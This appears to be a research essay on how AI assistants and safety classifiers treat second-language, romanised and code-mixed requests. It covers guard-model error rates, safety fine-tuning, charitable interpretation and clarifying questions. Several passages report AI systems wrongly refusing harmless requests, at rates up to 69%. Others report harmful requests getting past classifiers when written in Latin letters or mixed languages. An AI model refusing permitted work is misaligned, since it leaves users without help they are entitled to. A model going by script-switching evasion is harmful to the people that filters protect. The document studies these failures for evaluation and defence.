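*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, October 2026) tested the same 2,049 prompts in three forms: Bangla script, Latin letters, and Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu words. Because the requests are otherwise identical, any difference in results must come from the written form. The study covered three guard models and six general language models used as classifiers. One of the guard models was IndicGuard, which Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) introduced in *IndicGuard* for ten Indian languages.

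The table shows how often five of these models missed unsafe prompts and flagged safe ones:

| Model | Unsafe missed, Bangla script | Unsafe missed, Latin letters | Safe flagged, Bangla script | Safe flagged, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 54.4% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
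| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 49.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as many unsafe prompts in Latin letters as in Bangla script. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer in Latin letters but flagged almost a fifth of the safe prompts. Gemma 4 missed unsafe prompts about equally often in both scripts, nearly half the time, so a general model doesn't necessarily get worse when the script changes. Mixing in words from another language had much less effect than changing the script. The six general models missed an average of 47.0% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script, 49.1% in mixed text and 63.4% in Latin letters.

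The "unsafe" prompts include 314 offensive ones that, by the researchers' own standard, an assistant should answer helpfully. PolyGuard blocked 62% of these in Bangla script and 29% in Latin letters, so part of its apparent decline is an improvement. But it did get worse at catching the most dangerous prompts, blocking 83.8% in Bangla script and 55.5% in Latin letters.

The prompts differ somewhat from what Bangla speakers would type, because a translation model wrote the romanised versions and a program swapped in the foreign words without regard to grammar. Most of the safe prompts do resemble everyday requests. They are product reviews that the researchers turned into customer complaints using fixed templates, such as one asking how to get help from a seller. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 138 of the 698 safe prompts in Latin letters. Only 122 of the 698 weren't complaints, so it must have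 flagged at least about 16 harmless complaints.

Kabir and colleagues also trained their own guard model on all three forms, and it missed no more than 1% of unsafe prompts in any of them. The templates may have made this easier, since a classifier can learn to recognise their wording. Versions trained on only one script did much worse in the other. Measured by F1 averaged over four levels of harm, a version trained only on Bangla script scored 87.2 in that script and 39.4 in Latin letters, while one trained only on Latin letters scored 80.2 in Latin letters and 44.7 in Bangla script. A developer whose users write in both scripts therefore needs training data in both.

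### How both errors can rise together

A system that misses more harm does not necessarily block fewer harmless requests, though some changes do trade one error for the other. For example, many classifiers give each prompt a risk score and block it if the score is above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off lets through more harmful and harmless prompts, and lowering it blocks more of both.

Unfamiliar writing can also cause the classifier to detect less of a prompt's meaning, which makes its scores for harmful and harmless prompts more alike. Some harmful prompts then fall below the cut-off and some harmless ones rise above it, even though the cut-off hasn't changed.

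PolyGuard misclassified more Bangla prompts, both safe and unsafe, when they were written in Latin letters instead of Bangla script. The number of unsafe prompts it missed rose from about 442 to 816, out of 1,351. The number of safe prompts it flagged rose from about 16 to 39, out of 698, even though it flagged far fewer prompts in total.

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this over-refusal to harmless wording that appears in harmful training examples. If most of the Singlish in a model's safety training comes from abusive comments, the model could learn to treat Singlish itself as a sign of danger. It could still miss a harmful request phrased in a way that was absent from its training.

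Poor understanding can make an assistant look safer. Kabir and colleagues asked the six general models to answer the unsafe prompts as well as classify them. Command A+ complied with 32.0% of the harmful requests in Bangla script but only 17.8% in Latin letters. Its share of appropriate answers to offensive prompts, which usually deserve a useful reply, fell from 71.0% in Bangla script to 25.2% in Latin letters. The researchers conclude that it had failed to understand the prompts. GPT-4.1 mini, by contrast, complied with more harmful requests in Latin letters (53.0%) than in Bangla script (44.2%).

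Red-team tests, in which researchers deliberately look for weaknesses, have found that models give harmful answers more often when requests mix languages. The difference was small in one study, where the models complied with 36.6% of harmful requests in mixed text and 35.8% in Bangla script.

### Training the assistant to refuse

A developer can also train the assistant itself. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) did this for Singlish with SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for South-East Asian languages. They built prompts from forum comments and tested each trained model on 12,500 safe and 12,500 unsafe prompts.

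They compared three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a better and a worse answer to each prompt. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single answers, each labelled good or bad.

The researchers had pairs of answers only for unsafe prompts, where the better answer was a refusal. Each safe prompt had just one answer, so DPO couldn't use it. KTO could use both kinds of prompt, and the team also tried it with the unsafe ones alone:

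| Training | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original SEA-Lion) | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on safe and unsafe prompts | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO on unsafe prompts only | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| DPO on unsafe prompts only | 92.7% | 69.4% |

The last four models refuse almost all the unsafe prompts, so they would score about equally on a test with only unsafe prompts. On safe prompts, their refusal rates range from 1% to 69%. When the better answer in training is always a refusal, the model doesn't learn to tell harmless Singlish from harmful Singlish. Adding safe prompts to the KTO stage cut wrongful refusals from 30.6% to 1.0% without reducing refusals of unsafe prompts.

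According to the paper's abstract, the best method reduced toxicity by 99%, but its table shows toxic answers falling from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The 8.7% also looks too high, because the model refused 99.6% of the unsafe prompts. Nearly all the answers the automatic classifier labeled toxic must therefore have been refusals, perhaps including some that repeated the user's insults. Refusals were also identified by software, partly from openings such as "I cannot", so the refusal figures contain some error too.

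### Are ordinary non-native requests wrongly refused?

The best-known test of over-refusal, XSTest, has 250 safe English prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 that are unsafe. Bramhecha and colleagues report that IndicGuard wrongly refused 0.00% of the safe prompts, but their other figures don't support this. IndicGuard was right on 58.67% of all prompts, 58.57% of unsafe prompts and 100% of safe prompts. With 450 prompts, those percentages are consistent only if the researchers counted one prompt as safe and the other 449 as unsafe.

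The same figures imply that IndicGuard flagged 263 prompts. If these came from the standard set of 450, only 200 of which are harmful, it must have wrongly flagged at least 63 of the 250 safe prompts, or 25%. Kabir and colleagues' result is a better guide to how IndicGuard treats everyday text. They found that 4.7% to 10.6% of safe Bangla prompts were flagged, depending on the written form.

Newer assistants seem to do well on the English tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models thousands of prompts in September 2026 and describes the classic over-refusal tests as nearly saturated, meaning they leave little room for improvement.

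Results in other languages are less reassuring. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts. Answers in African languages missed the point or made no sense more often than answers in English, though refusal rates were not clearly higher. A count of refusals would leave out these answers, even though they help the user no more than a refusal does.

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested older models on removing hate speech from text. The models wrongly refused much more often in Spanish than in Chinese. Sentence length didn't explain the difference, and the paper suggests informal or idiomatic wording as a possible cause. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes over-refusal in mid-sized European languages as underexplored.

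Most of these tests use prompts, often translated, that researchers chose because they sound dangerous. *CSSBench* (2026) used a language model to rewrite its harmless Chinese prompts to sound like everyday conversation instead of translated English. The rewritten prompts are more realistic for native Chinese speakers, but they don't test how assistants respond to second-language writing.

No published study seems to measure how often assistants wrongly refuse ordinary requests from people writing in a second language. The condescending refusals described earlier were responses to standard English questions with biographies placed before them, so they don't show how often this happens. Lim and colleagues' Singlish prompts and the Bangla complaints are the closest evidence, but neither represents learner English.

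Over-refusal could therefore be either rare or fairly common for second-language writers. It is worth investigating because learners do sometimes choose words with an unintended violent or sexual meaning, as the tenant did with "shoot". Deciding how to respond when such a request might really be dangerous is part of the wider problem of working out what a user meant.

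## Working out what a user meant and when to ask

Charitable interpretation means reading a request as the most plausible thing its writer meant, even when the literal words say something else. For example, a user who asks "How can I shoot the landlord's flat so he cannot blame me after?" probably wants to photograph it. Tenants often take pictures of a flat before they leave, and someone learning English might well use "shoot" to mean taking a picture. Charitable interpretation usually works, but an assistant also has to notice when it is unsure and decide whether to ask.

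### Interpretation as inference

The reasoning about the tenant's photographs fits a standard formula from probability:

P(meaning | words) ∝ P(words | meaning) × P(meaning)

P(meaning), the prior, is how probable a meaning was before the reader saw the message. P(words | meaning), the likelihood, is how likely someone with that meaning in mind would be to choose those words. The reader multiplies the two for each possible meaning, then divides each product by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1.

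The likelihood that someone would use particular words for a given meaning depends on who is writing. A fluent writer who wants a deposit back would almost never call it "money of guarantee", but a learner easily might. A reader who expects more errors can rule out fewer meanings from the exact words and has to rely more on what people usually want.

*Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood* (Gibson, Tan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people interpret speech this way. American native speakers of English listened to odd sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and answered a question about each one. For this sentence, the question was whether the daughter had received something, and "yes" meant that the listener had mentally added the missing "to". Two speakers recorded every sentence twice, once with a strong foreign accent and once in native or near-native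 English.

The table shows how often listeners took the sentences literally in the first three experiments, averaged over the two speakers:

| Sentence | Foreign accent | No accent |
|---|---|---|
| The mother gave the candle the daughter | 37% | 57% |
| The mother gave the daughter to the candle | 60% | 77% |
| The businessman benefited the tax law | 59% | 75% |
| The tax law benefited from the businessman | 74% | 88% |
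| The ball kicked the girl | 93% | 95% |
| The girl was kicked by the ball | 93% | 94% |

For the first four kinds of sentence, listeners chose the literal reading 14 to 21 percentage points less often when the speaker had an accent. In three repeat experiments, where the same speaker also said some sensible sentences, the difference was 7 to 11 points. Mishearing doesn't explain the difference, because a separate group of listeners wrote down what they heard and nearly always got it right.

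The accent made no reliable difference to the last two kinds. "The mother gave the candle the daughter" needs only one small word to make sense, but "The ball kicked the girl" needs two, "was" and "by". Listeners seem to have thought even a learner was unlikely to drop both. A charitable reader should therefore accept a sensible meaning only if the writer could plausibly have intended it with those words.

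Chen, Chau and Schroeder (2026), in *People leniently interpret sentences from second-language accented and language disordered speakers*, replicated the result and found the same leniency towards people with language disorders. Gibson and colleagues used only two speakers, and accented speech differs from text with typos. But in earlier written experiments by some of the same researchers, people were also more likely to give an odd sentence a sensible meaning when they read it among many others with spelling mistakes and missing words.

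Listeners can also be too charitable. Gibson and colleagues describe a German experiment from 1994 in which people read sentences that put the object before the verb and the subject after it. This order is correct but uncommon, and the word endings showed which noun was the subject. When the experimenter who gave the instructions had an English accent, readers often ignored the endings and took the first noun as the subject, "correcting" grammar that was already right.

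An assistant that expects errors might mistake a learner's unusual request for one. Suppose a tenant has agreed that the landlord will keep the deposit in place of the last month's rent, and writes, "I don't want that he gives me back the deposit." Because most tenants want their deposit back, the assistant might treat "don't" as a mistake, but the tenant means it, even though the sentence's grammar is imperfect.

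### What people do in second-language conversation

People often carry on past an unclear word, hoping that it will become clear later or turn out not to matter. This is known as "letting it pass". *The discursive accomplishment of normality* (Firth, 1996) describes it as one way that people kept the talk looking normal in business conversations in English, which they all spoke as a second language.

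Letting an unclear word pass suits a conversation with many short turns, but is less suited to an assistant, which often writes a whole letter or carries out a whole task in one reply. Any misunderstanding can then end up in the letter.

Researchers who study second-language conversation distinguish two ways of asking what someone meant. A clarification request leaves the answer open, as in "What do you mean by 'money of guarantee'?" A confirmation check offers a guess, as in "Do you mean the deposit?" The check is easier for users with limited English because they can just say yes, but they may also say yes by mistake, particularly if the guess contains a word they don't know.

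A wrong guess can still be useful if the user recognises that it is wrong. In *When Language Learners Code-Switch*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) recorded 39 Korean learners practising spoken English with a GPT-4o-based partner. One learner said that people eat cold noodles with vinegar and *gyeoja*, which is Korean for mustard. The partner asked whether the learner meant *gyoja* and explained that these are tasty dumplings. The learner said no and described "a spicy yellowish thing". The error may have come from the speech recognition or the model's Korean. Because the partner had stated its guess, the learner could correct it in one turn.

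### A dangerous reading

The stakes are higher if a user asks how many pills to take "for finish". They probably want to know how many they need to complete a course of treatment, but they could be asking how many would end their life.

Suppose that among people who ask about finishing something with pills, 98% mean the treatment and 2% mean their life. A fluent writer with the ordinary question would rarely put it this way, so the likelihood of the wording is only 0.01. For someone who means their life, it is 0.20. A learner with the ordinary question is much more likely to write "for finish", so that likelihood rises to 0.10:

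| Meaning | Prior | Likelihood, fluent writer | Prior × likelihood | Likelihood, learner | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the treatment | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| End their life | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.004 |

For a fluent writer, the probability of the dangerous meaning is 0.004 / (0.0098 + 0.004), or 0.29. For a learner, it is 0.004 / (0.098 + 0.004), or about 0.04. An assistant that treated a learner as a fluent writer would therefore estimate a probability about seven times too high.

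The assistant should still ask before answering, even though the probability that someone is in danger is only about 0.04. Suppose the harm of missing a person in danger is 100 and the harm of asking an extra question is 1. Answering without asking then has an expected harm of 0.039 × 100, or 3.9, compared with 1 for asking.

Asking remains the better choice even if these numbers are off by a good deal. If the question reveals the danger in only 80% of cases, the expected cost of asking is 1 plus a fifth of 3.9, or about 1.8. If a patient finds the question upsetting, and its cost is 3 instead of 1, asking is still slightly better. With the original costs, answering at once would be better only if the prior for the dangerous meaning were below about 0.5%. Most people would probably consider missing someone in danger far more than 100 times as bad as asking an extra question.

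Other evidence matters as much as the user's English. If earlier messages sounded hopeless and raised the prior from 0.02 to 0.10, the learner's probability would rise from 0.04 to 0.18. An assistant that has decided a user is "just a learner" could miss the significance of those messages.

The wording of the question matters too. "You mean the treatment, right?" makes it easy for someone in danger to say yes, and a hint such as "Is everything OK?" may be too vague for a learner to understand. The assistant shouldn't give a number until it knows what the user meant. It could say that the right number depends on the medicine and that the label or a pharmacist can confirm it, then ask directly, "Do you mean finishing your treatment, or are you thinking about ending your life?"

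### When to answer at once

Most requests carry much less risk. Suppose the tenant pastes in a draft email and writes, "Please make it more educated." The tenant probably means "polite," from the Spanish *educado*, but might want more sophisticated language. Say the probability of "polite" is 0.9. A wrong guess would mean one more message and a new draft, say a loss of 3 on the same invented scale. The expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × 3, or 0.3, which is less than the loss of 1 from asking, so the assistant should write a polite version.

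The general rule is to ask when

P(wrong guess) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

tianpan.co's *Clarification Budgets* (2026), a practitioner's essay about AI agents, presents the same trade-off as the parameter that most agents lack. An agent that asks four questions before doing anything drives its users away, and one that never asks produces work they have to redo and stop trusting. The essay offers no measurements, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

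The rule leaves out a third option, a reply that works under both meanings. A short, polite, well-written email would satisfy the tenant whichever sense of "educated" they meant.

Clarifying questions are also harder for some users to answer than for others. Explaining something again can take much longer in a second language than in a first, and a person who has just struggled to write one message may give up if they have to write another. Assistants should still ask, but they should keep to one short question that the user can answer in a word or two, or in their first language.

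### Four ways to respond

Consider the learner who wrote, "The landlord spoke with my sister and says that has to pay the cleaning," and wanted help with a reply. The sentence doesn't show who has to pay. An assistant could respond in four ways:

| Response | What the assistant does | Wrong guesses | Extra turns | Condescension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal reading | Treats the words as exact | Many, when the wording is faulty | None at first | Low, though it can seem obtuse |
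| Best guess | Writes a reply disputing the charge | Few, but hard for the user to notice | None if right | Low |
| Stated assumption | Does the same, and says it assumed the sister has to pay | Few, and easier to notice | None if right | Low |
| Clarifying question | Asks who has to pay | Fewest | Always one | Higher, if it asks often or blames the user's English |

The one advantage of literal reading is that the assistant doesn't replace the user's request with a more ordinary one. It is the right policy for quotations, names, code, and contracts where each word counts. As a general policy, it fails second-language writers most, because their words are more likely to differ from what they mean. Here it doesn't settle what the user meant, because the sentence has no subject.

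The choice between the other three depends on how likely the user is to catch a mistake. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the sister has to pay. If it guesses silently and gets it wrong, the tenant might send the landlord a letter about the wrong thing. If we score that as a loss of 20, the expected loss is 2. If the assistant states its assumption and the tenant spots the mistake, the tenant only needs another draft, a loss of, say, 4, and the expected loss falls to 0.4. Asking has a loss of 1, so stating the assumption is the best of the three.

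If the tenant overlooks the assumption half the time because it comes after a long letter in English, the expected loss is 0.1 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4), or 1.2, and asking becomes the better choice. An assumption is only useful if the user reads and understands it. It should come before the draft, in plain words or in the user's first language, and mention the people involved, as in "I understood that your landlord wants your sister to pay."

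Stating an assumption works badly for the question about pills. Someone in danger has no reason to correct "I'm assuming you mean the treatment", and they already have the information. Stating an assumption also works badly when an assistant takes an action for the user that it can't undo, such as sending the letter itself, because the harm is done before the user can object.

A request for clarification can be condescending even when it is justified. Saying "I don't understand your English" blames the user's language. It is better to ask only for the missing fact, as in "Who has to pay for the cleaning, your sister or the landlord?", which the assistant would also ask a fluent writer who had left it out. If an assistant checks every request from someone who writes imperfectly, even those with only one sensible meaning, that person has to do more work for each answer than a fluent user does.

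A model also has to act on its own uncertainty, which the small models in Kang and Kim's translation experiments often failed to do. *Clarification Budgets* attributes this to training, arguing that learning to predict text rewards a model for committing to an answer, while training on human ratings rewards politeness and occasionally produces too many questions. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

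### Can someone exploit charity?

If an assistant gives learners the benefit of the doubt, someone with bad intentions could write like a learner to get it. This could sometimes work. In the pill example, learner-like wording lowers the probability of the dangerous meaning from 0.29 to 0.04. If missing that meaning is 100 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, the assistant asks in either case. If it were only 10 times as bad, the assistant would still ask the fluent writer (2.9 against 1) but not the one who writes like a learner (0.39 against 1).

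The main reply to this objection is that reading a request charitably should change what an assistant thinks it means, but not what the assistant will do once the meaning is clear. If the assistant takes the tenant's question about shooting the flat to be about photography, it can suggest photographing every room, any existing damage and the meter readings. Someone who wanted to fire a gun and was only pretending to be a learner would find nothing useful in that advice, and could have got it by asking about photography in good English.

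The reply is weaker when one answer serves both purposes. "How I can open the door of flat without key?" is missing words but has only one meaning. The assistant doesn't know whose flat it is, and the user's English is not evidence either way, so it shouldn't make the assistant more or less willing to help than it would be with a fluent writer. The same problem arises with the question about pills, since a number could be dangerous whichever meaning the assistant assumed. In such cases, the assistant has to judge the possible harm of the answer itself.

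Widespread pretending would also change the calculation, because the likelihoods depend on how people with each intention actually write. If people with harmful aims started to write like learners, that style would become weaker evidence of a harmless meaning, and an assistant with up-to-date estimates would become less charitable. Real learners would then face more questions and refusals. This is a good reason to limit charity to working out what the user meant, so that people gain little from faking a learner's style.

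Never reading prompts charitably wouldn't remove the risk either, because a system that misreads unfamiliar writing can miss harmful requests as well as block harmless ones.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the guidelines from an earlier version of the spec, including "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." This guideline covers two of the four responses above.

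In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To prevent this, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. This is close to the rule about the consequences of a wrong guess, which are serious when the action is deleting files. "Clean up" is ordinary fluent English, so assistants can misunderstand fluent speakers in this way too.

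OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values, while remaining under human oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people want.

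That guidance could help or harm second-language users. A stored note that the tenant is learning English helps a model work out what "educated" means in their message, but it is poor evidence of how much detail they want on tenancy law. The condescending replies described earlier show the risk of a model using a person's background to decide what they can handle.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The sister's cleaning bill is difficult because the right response depends on how sure the assistant is and how easily the user could spot a mistake.

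OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target and doesn't claim that its models already follow it perfectly. The Spec is therefore evidence of what the company is aiming for, and only tests can show how often a model asks for clarification when it should.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), also used in training, says that Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. A learner can suffer from either mistake, whether the assistant reads "educated" literally or decides that the tenant must want the deposit back after all.

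### Correcting the user's language

An assistant that has worked out what a learner meant could also point out the mistake. Whether it should depends on why the person is writing. The tenant came for help with a landlord, and a note about the present perfect would get in the way. *Clarification Budgets* doesn't count such corrections, but they take up the user's attention much as an unnecessary question does.

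Many competent users of a second language don't regard themselves as learners at work. In *Doing not being a foreign language learner*, Firth describes colleagues in an international workplace who use non-standard English but, as the title suggests, try not to act as language learners. An assistant that corrects such people's English unasked treats them as learners, which they have been trying to avoid.

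Park, Han and colleagues' recordings show that even in language practice, a correction often isn't what the person needs. Over six weeks of practice, 39 learners produced 675 conversations. Nobody told them to mix languages. The 19 learners whose partner acted as though it knew only English used Korean in 3.4% of what they said, compared with 12.0% for the 20 whose partner also understood Korean.

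The researchers classified every switch by what it did in the conversation. These are six of their 13 categories, and one switch could belong to several:

| What the learner was doing | Example | Share of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Referring to something in Korean culture | Naming a holiday or a dish | 44.4% |
| Using a Korean word without any signal of why | "I'm trying to write a" + the Korean for "personal statement" | 27.8% |
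| Saying something in Korean, then rephrasing it in English | The Korean for "one full turn", then "one cycle, one circle" | 9.9% |
| Clarifying English with a Korean word | "Some bad smell", then the Korean for "fishy smell" | 7.3% |
| Asking for the English word | "What do you say" + the Korean for "puberty" + "in English?" | 4.0% |
| Saying that they couldn't find the English word | "I can't remember the English word for" + the Korean for "species" | 3.1% |

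In at most about 7% of switches to Korean, learners openly asked for an English word or admitted that they lacked one. Some of the other switches probably came from gaps in vocabulary too, since learners sometimes hesitated or laughed with embarrassment around them. But a conversation partner that translated every Korean word into English would often be giving help that learners hadn't asked for. For example, a learner who names a Korean holiday may want to talk about the holiday.

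Park and colleagues recommend that a tutor identify the function of a language switch before deciding whether to help. If the switch is a request for a word, the tutor should supply it, while a cultural reference may call for interest or a follow-up question. Models aren't yet reliable at the first step. The researchers gave six models from 2026 the conversation so far and asked them to identify each switch's function. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, matching the human labels in 72.3% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched only 29.2%. The scoring was strict, because a model that found only one of two functions was marked wrong.

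When the partner did supply a word, some learners used it straight away. One asked for the English of a Korean verb, was told "grill" or "bake", and then talked about "grilled meat". Another was told that the document they were writing is called a "self-introduction letter" or a "personal statement" and repeated "self-introduction letter", which is less idiomatic for a job application. Using a word once doesn't show that a person has learned it. A third learner remembered that the partner had taught them the English name of a fish but couldn't recall the name.

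An assistant can offer this kind of help without interrupting. If the tenant writes "money of guarantee" and the assistant replies, "Your landlord should return your deposit," the tenant sees the right word in use and can adopt or ignore it. The reply also shows how the assistant understood the phrase, so a tenant who meant something else can say so. To prepare for their study, Park and colleagues had eight Korean students write the replies they would like from a practice partner. The students' answers included this indirect method, direct translations, requests for an explanation and simply carrying on with the conversation. Eight people are too few to show which is best, but the range of their answers suggests that no single policy would suit everyone.

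An assistant should explicitly correct a mistake without being asked when the mistake would cause trouble outside the conversation. If the tenant plans to tell the landlord, "I will shoot your flat on Friday," the assistant should say that this could sound like a threat and suggest "take photos of". The same goes for a wrong date, a missing "not" or a word with a legal meaning in something the user is about to send. For harmless mistakes, the assistant can wait until the user asks, or offer once to point them out and remember the answer.

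## Building tests with realistic non-native prompts

A developer can check how well an assistant handles second-language requests with a paired test, which gives the assistant the same request in two wordings and compares the answers. One version might be the tenant's request as typed, and the other a fluent rewrite. The comparison is informative only if the first version resembles what real people write and the second asks for the same thing.

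### Choosing the users and tasks

A team should start with the people who use its product and what they ask for. Non-native speakers are too varied to test as one group, so the team should record each writer's first language and level of English, and whether they use a phone or a translation tool. A short placement test is safer than asking people to rate themselves, as Reusens and colleagues did.

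The test should replace exam questions with everyday tasks, such as writing emails, explaining official letters, answering questions about health and money, and correcting a text. It should also include harmless requests that a filter might mistake for dangerous ones, such as the tenant's question about how to "shoot" the flat.

### Where the prompts can come from

| Source | What is realistic | What is missing |
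|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Tasks, typing habits, mixed languages | Usually the writer's first language, their intended meaning and a fluent version |
| Commissioned writing | The English of people whose background is known | A real need behind the request |
| Learner corpora | Errors at known levels, sometimes with corrections | Requests, since most texts are essays or exercises |
| Rule-based errors | Single types of error in controlled amounts | Word choice, organisation, avoided constructions |
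| Simulated learners | Whole texts on any task, in any quantity | Assurance that real learners write this way |

Chat logs are the best record of what people ask. WildChat and ShareLM, the two collections that Zhou and colleagues used to build FABLE, contain real conversations with AI models. But a log doesn't usually show the writer's first language. A team could guess it from the text, but would mostly find the writers whose English most obviously shows signs of another language. Later messages can help show what a user meant, as when the tenant replies, "No, I mean the deposit."

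Cleaning the logs can remove the messages a team most needs. Zhou and colleagues split each prompt into sentences, used a program to identify each sentence's language, and kept the prompt only if every sentence was in the same language, with a confidence above 0.6. This filter would discard the tenant's mixed message, which has a mostly Spanish sentence followed by an English one. It would probably keep a single Spanish sentence with one English noun, so the remaining data would look less mixed than people's real messages. Romanised Hindi and badly misspelled English may also disappear if the program is unsure of their language.

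The filter suited a study of Chinese and English prompts. A team that wants mixed-language prompts should keep the ones its filter rejects, ask bilingual readers to sort a sample, and report how many prompts each step removed.

Researchers who commission prompts can find out each writer's language background. Reusens and colleagues recruited their writers directly, paid them at least €12.11 an hour and asked about their first language, their level of English and how often they used it. They rejected 162 entries that were off topic, gave away the answer, broke the required format or showed that the writer had misunderstood the task. Rejecting entries for misunderstanding needs care, because people with weaker English are more likely to misunderstand instructions written in English.

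Giving people instructions in their first language would reduce this problem and stop them from copying English phrases from the instructions. They could also say what they want in their first language before writing the request in English, which would give the team a record of the intended meaning that chat logs lack. People may still write differently for a researcher than they would if their own deposit were at stake.

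Learner corpora are collections of texts by people studying a language. Nguyen (2026), in *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, used three of them. One, Write & Improve, has 5,050 final texts by 766 learners. People corrected most of these texts with as few changes as possible, so the corpus already contains matched pairs of original and corrected writing. TOEFL11 has 1,100 exam essays from 2006 and 2007 for each of 11 first languages, according to Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*. An exam essay is realistic material for a request such as "Please correct my essay," though it isn't itself a request for help.

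A program can also add errors to fluent text by rule. The one described in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) adds errors in spelling, verbs, prepositions and determiners (words such as "the" and "some"). These are among the most frequent types of error, but together they account for only 37% to 43% of the corrections in three learner corpora. The program also leaves in structures that a learner might avoid, which *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) notes are easy to overlook. For example, a long legal question with three articles removed still has the complex sentences of a fluent writer.

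### Turning benchmarks into learner English

Trans-EnV, the tool behind the second-language results for ChatGPT-5.2 described earlier, combines rules with a language model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-EnV*, used it to rewrite six benchmarks in 18 English dialects and 20 kinds of learner English. The learner versions cover ten first languages at two levels, A (basic) and B (intermediate). The tool makes them in three steps:

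1. A model replaces advanced words until at most about 15% are above the target level. If it can't, the tool drops the question.
2. The model removes grammar that learners at that level haven't yet mastered and adds errors typical of the first language. The researchers found these errors by running a grammar checker over learner essays and comparing first languages at the same level.
3. After each change to the grammar, a second model checks whether the meaning is still the same and rejects the change if it isn't.

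All seven models that Lee and colleagues tested did much worse on the learner versions. On school maths problems, o4-mini scored 96.4% on the originals, 94.2% on average in the dialects and 76.5% in level A learner English. GPT-4o-mini scored 93.0%, 90.5% and 71.9%.

Some of this drop probably comes from rewrites that changed the meaning of the questions. When people reviewed rewrites that the checking model had accepted, about one in six did not preserve the meaning. The model was instructed to ignore missing or wrong prepositions, yet "rose by 20%" and "rose to 20%" need different calculations.

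Six of the seven models lost between 19 and 21 points on the maths problems at level A. Liu and colleagues used the same tool and found losses of 19 to 22 points on these problems, although their models ranged from ChatGPT-5.2 to the small Llama 3 8B. These similar losses also suggest that the models did not simply find learner English hard to read, because the strongest should then have recovered more of the meaning than the weakest.

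A rule for leaving out the subject of a sentence may be largely responsible. Trans-EnV has this rule for six of the ten first languages (Arabic, Mandarin, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish), and these six have the lowest maths scores at level A. A problem about two people's cars may have no answer if it leaves out who sold them. Lee and colleagues suggest that models do worse on Arabic- and Turkish-style English because they have seen less text in those languages. But models scored about as low on maths in Spanish-style English, even though there is plenty of Spanish online.

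On WinoGrande, where each question has two options and guessing would score 50%, every model averaged between 38% and 48% at level A. If the rewriting had only made the questions unclear, scores should have fallen to about 50%. The lower scores suggest that the rewriting changed some of the correct answers, or that models often chose neither option.

Spanish speakers sometimes leave out the subject when writing in English, as when a tenant writes "says that has to pay the cleaning". Such a prompt is realistic, but the right response may be to ask who has to pay, and a test that accepts only one fixed answer would mark that as wrong.

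Trans-EnV could also rewrite only 51.6% of the questions in the MMLU exam benchmark in level A vocabulary and left out the rest, so a team should compare those scores with scores on the fluent versions of the same questions. The tool is useful for quickly finding weaknesses across many first languages, but its scores are poor estimates of how much accuracy real learners lose, at least until people have checked the rewritten questions.

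### How closely simulated learners match real ones

A team could instead ask a model to write like a learner. In *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?* (2025), Gao, Wu and colleagues gave 2024 models notes and sample dialogues about a first language, then compared the models' English with interviews of Asian learners. With this help, GPT-4o generally came closer to the real learners on seven of eight features, such as tense agreement and pronoun use. But the comparison measured how often each feature occurred, not whether it was correct, so a simulated learner could use the past tense as often as a real one and still make different mistakes.

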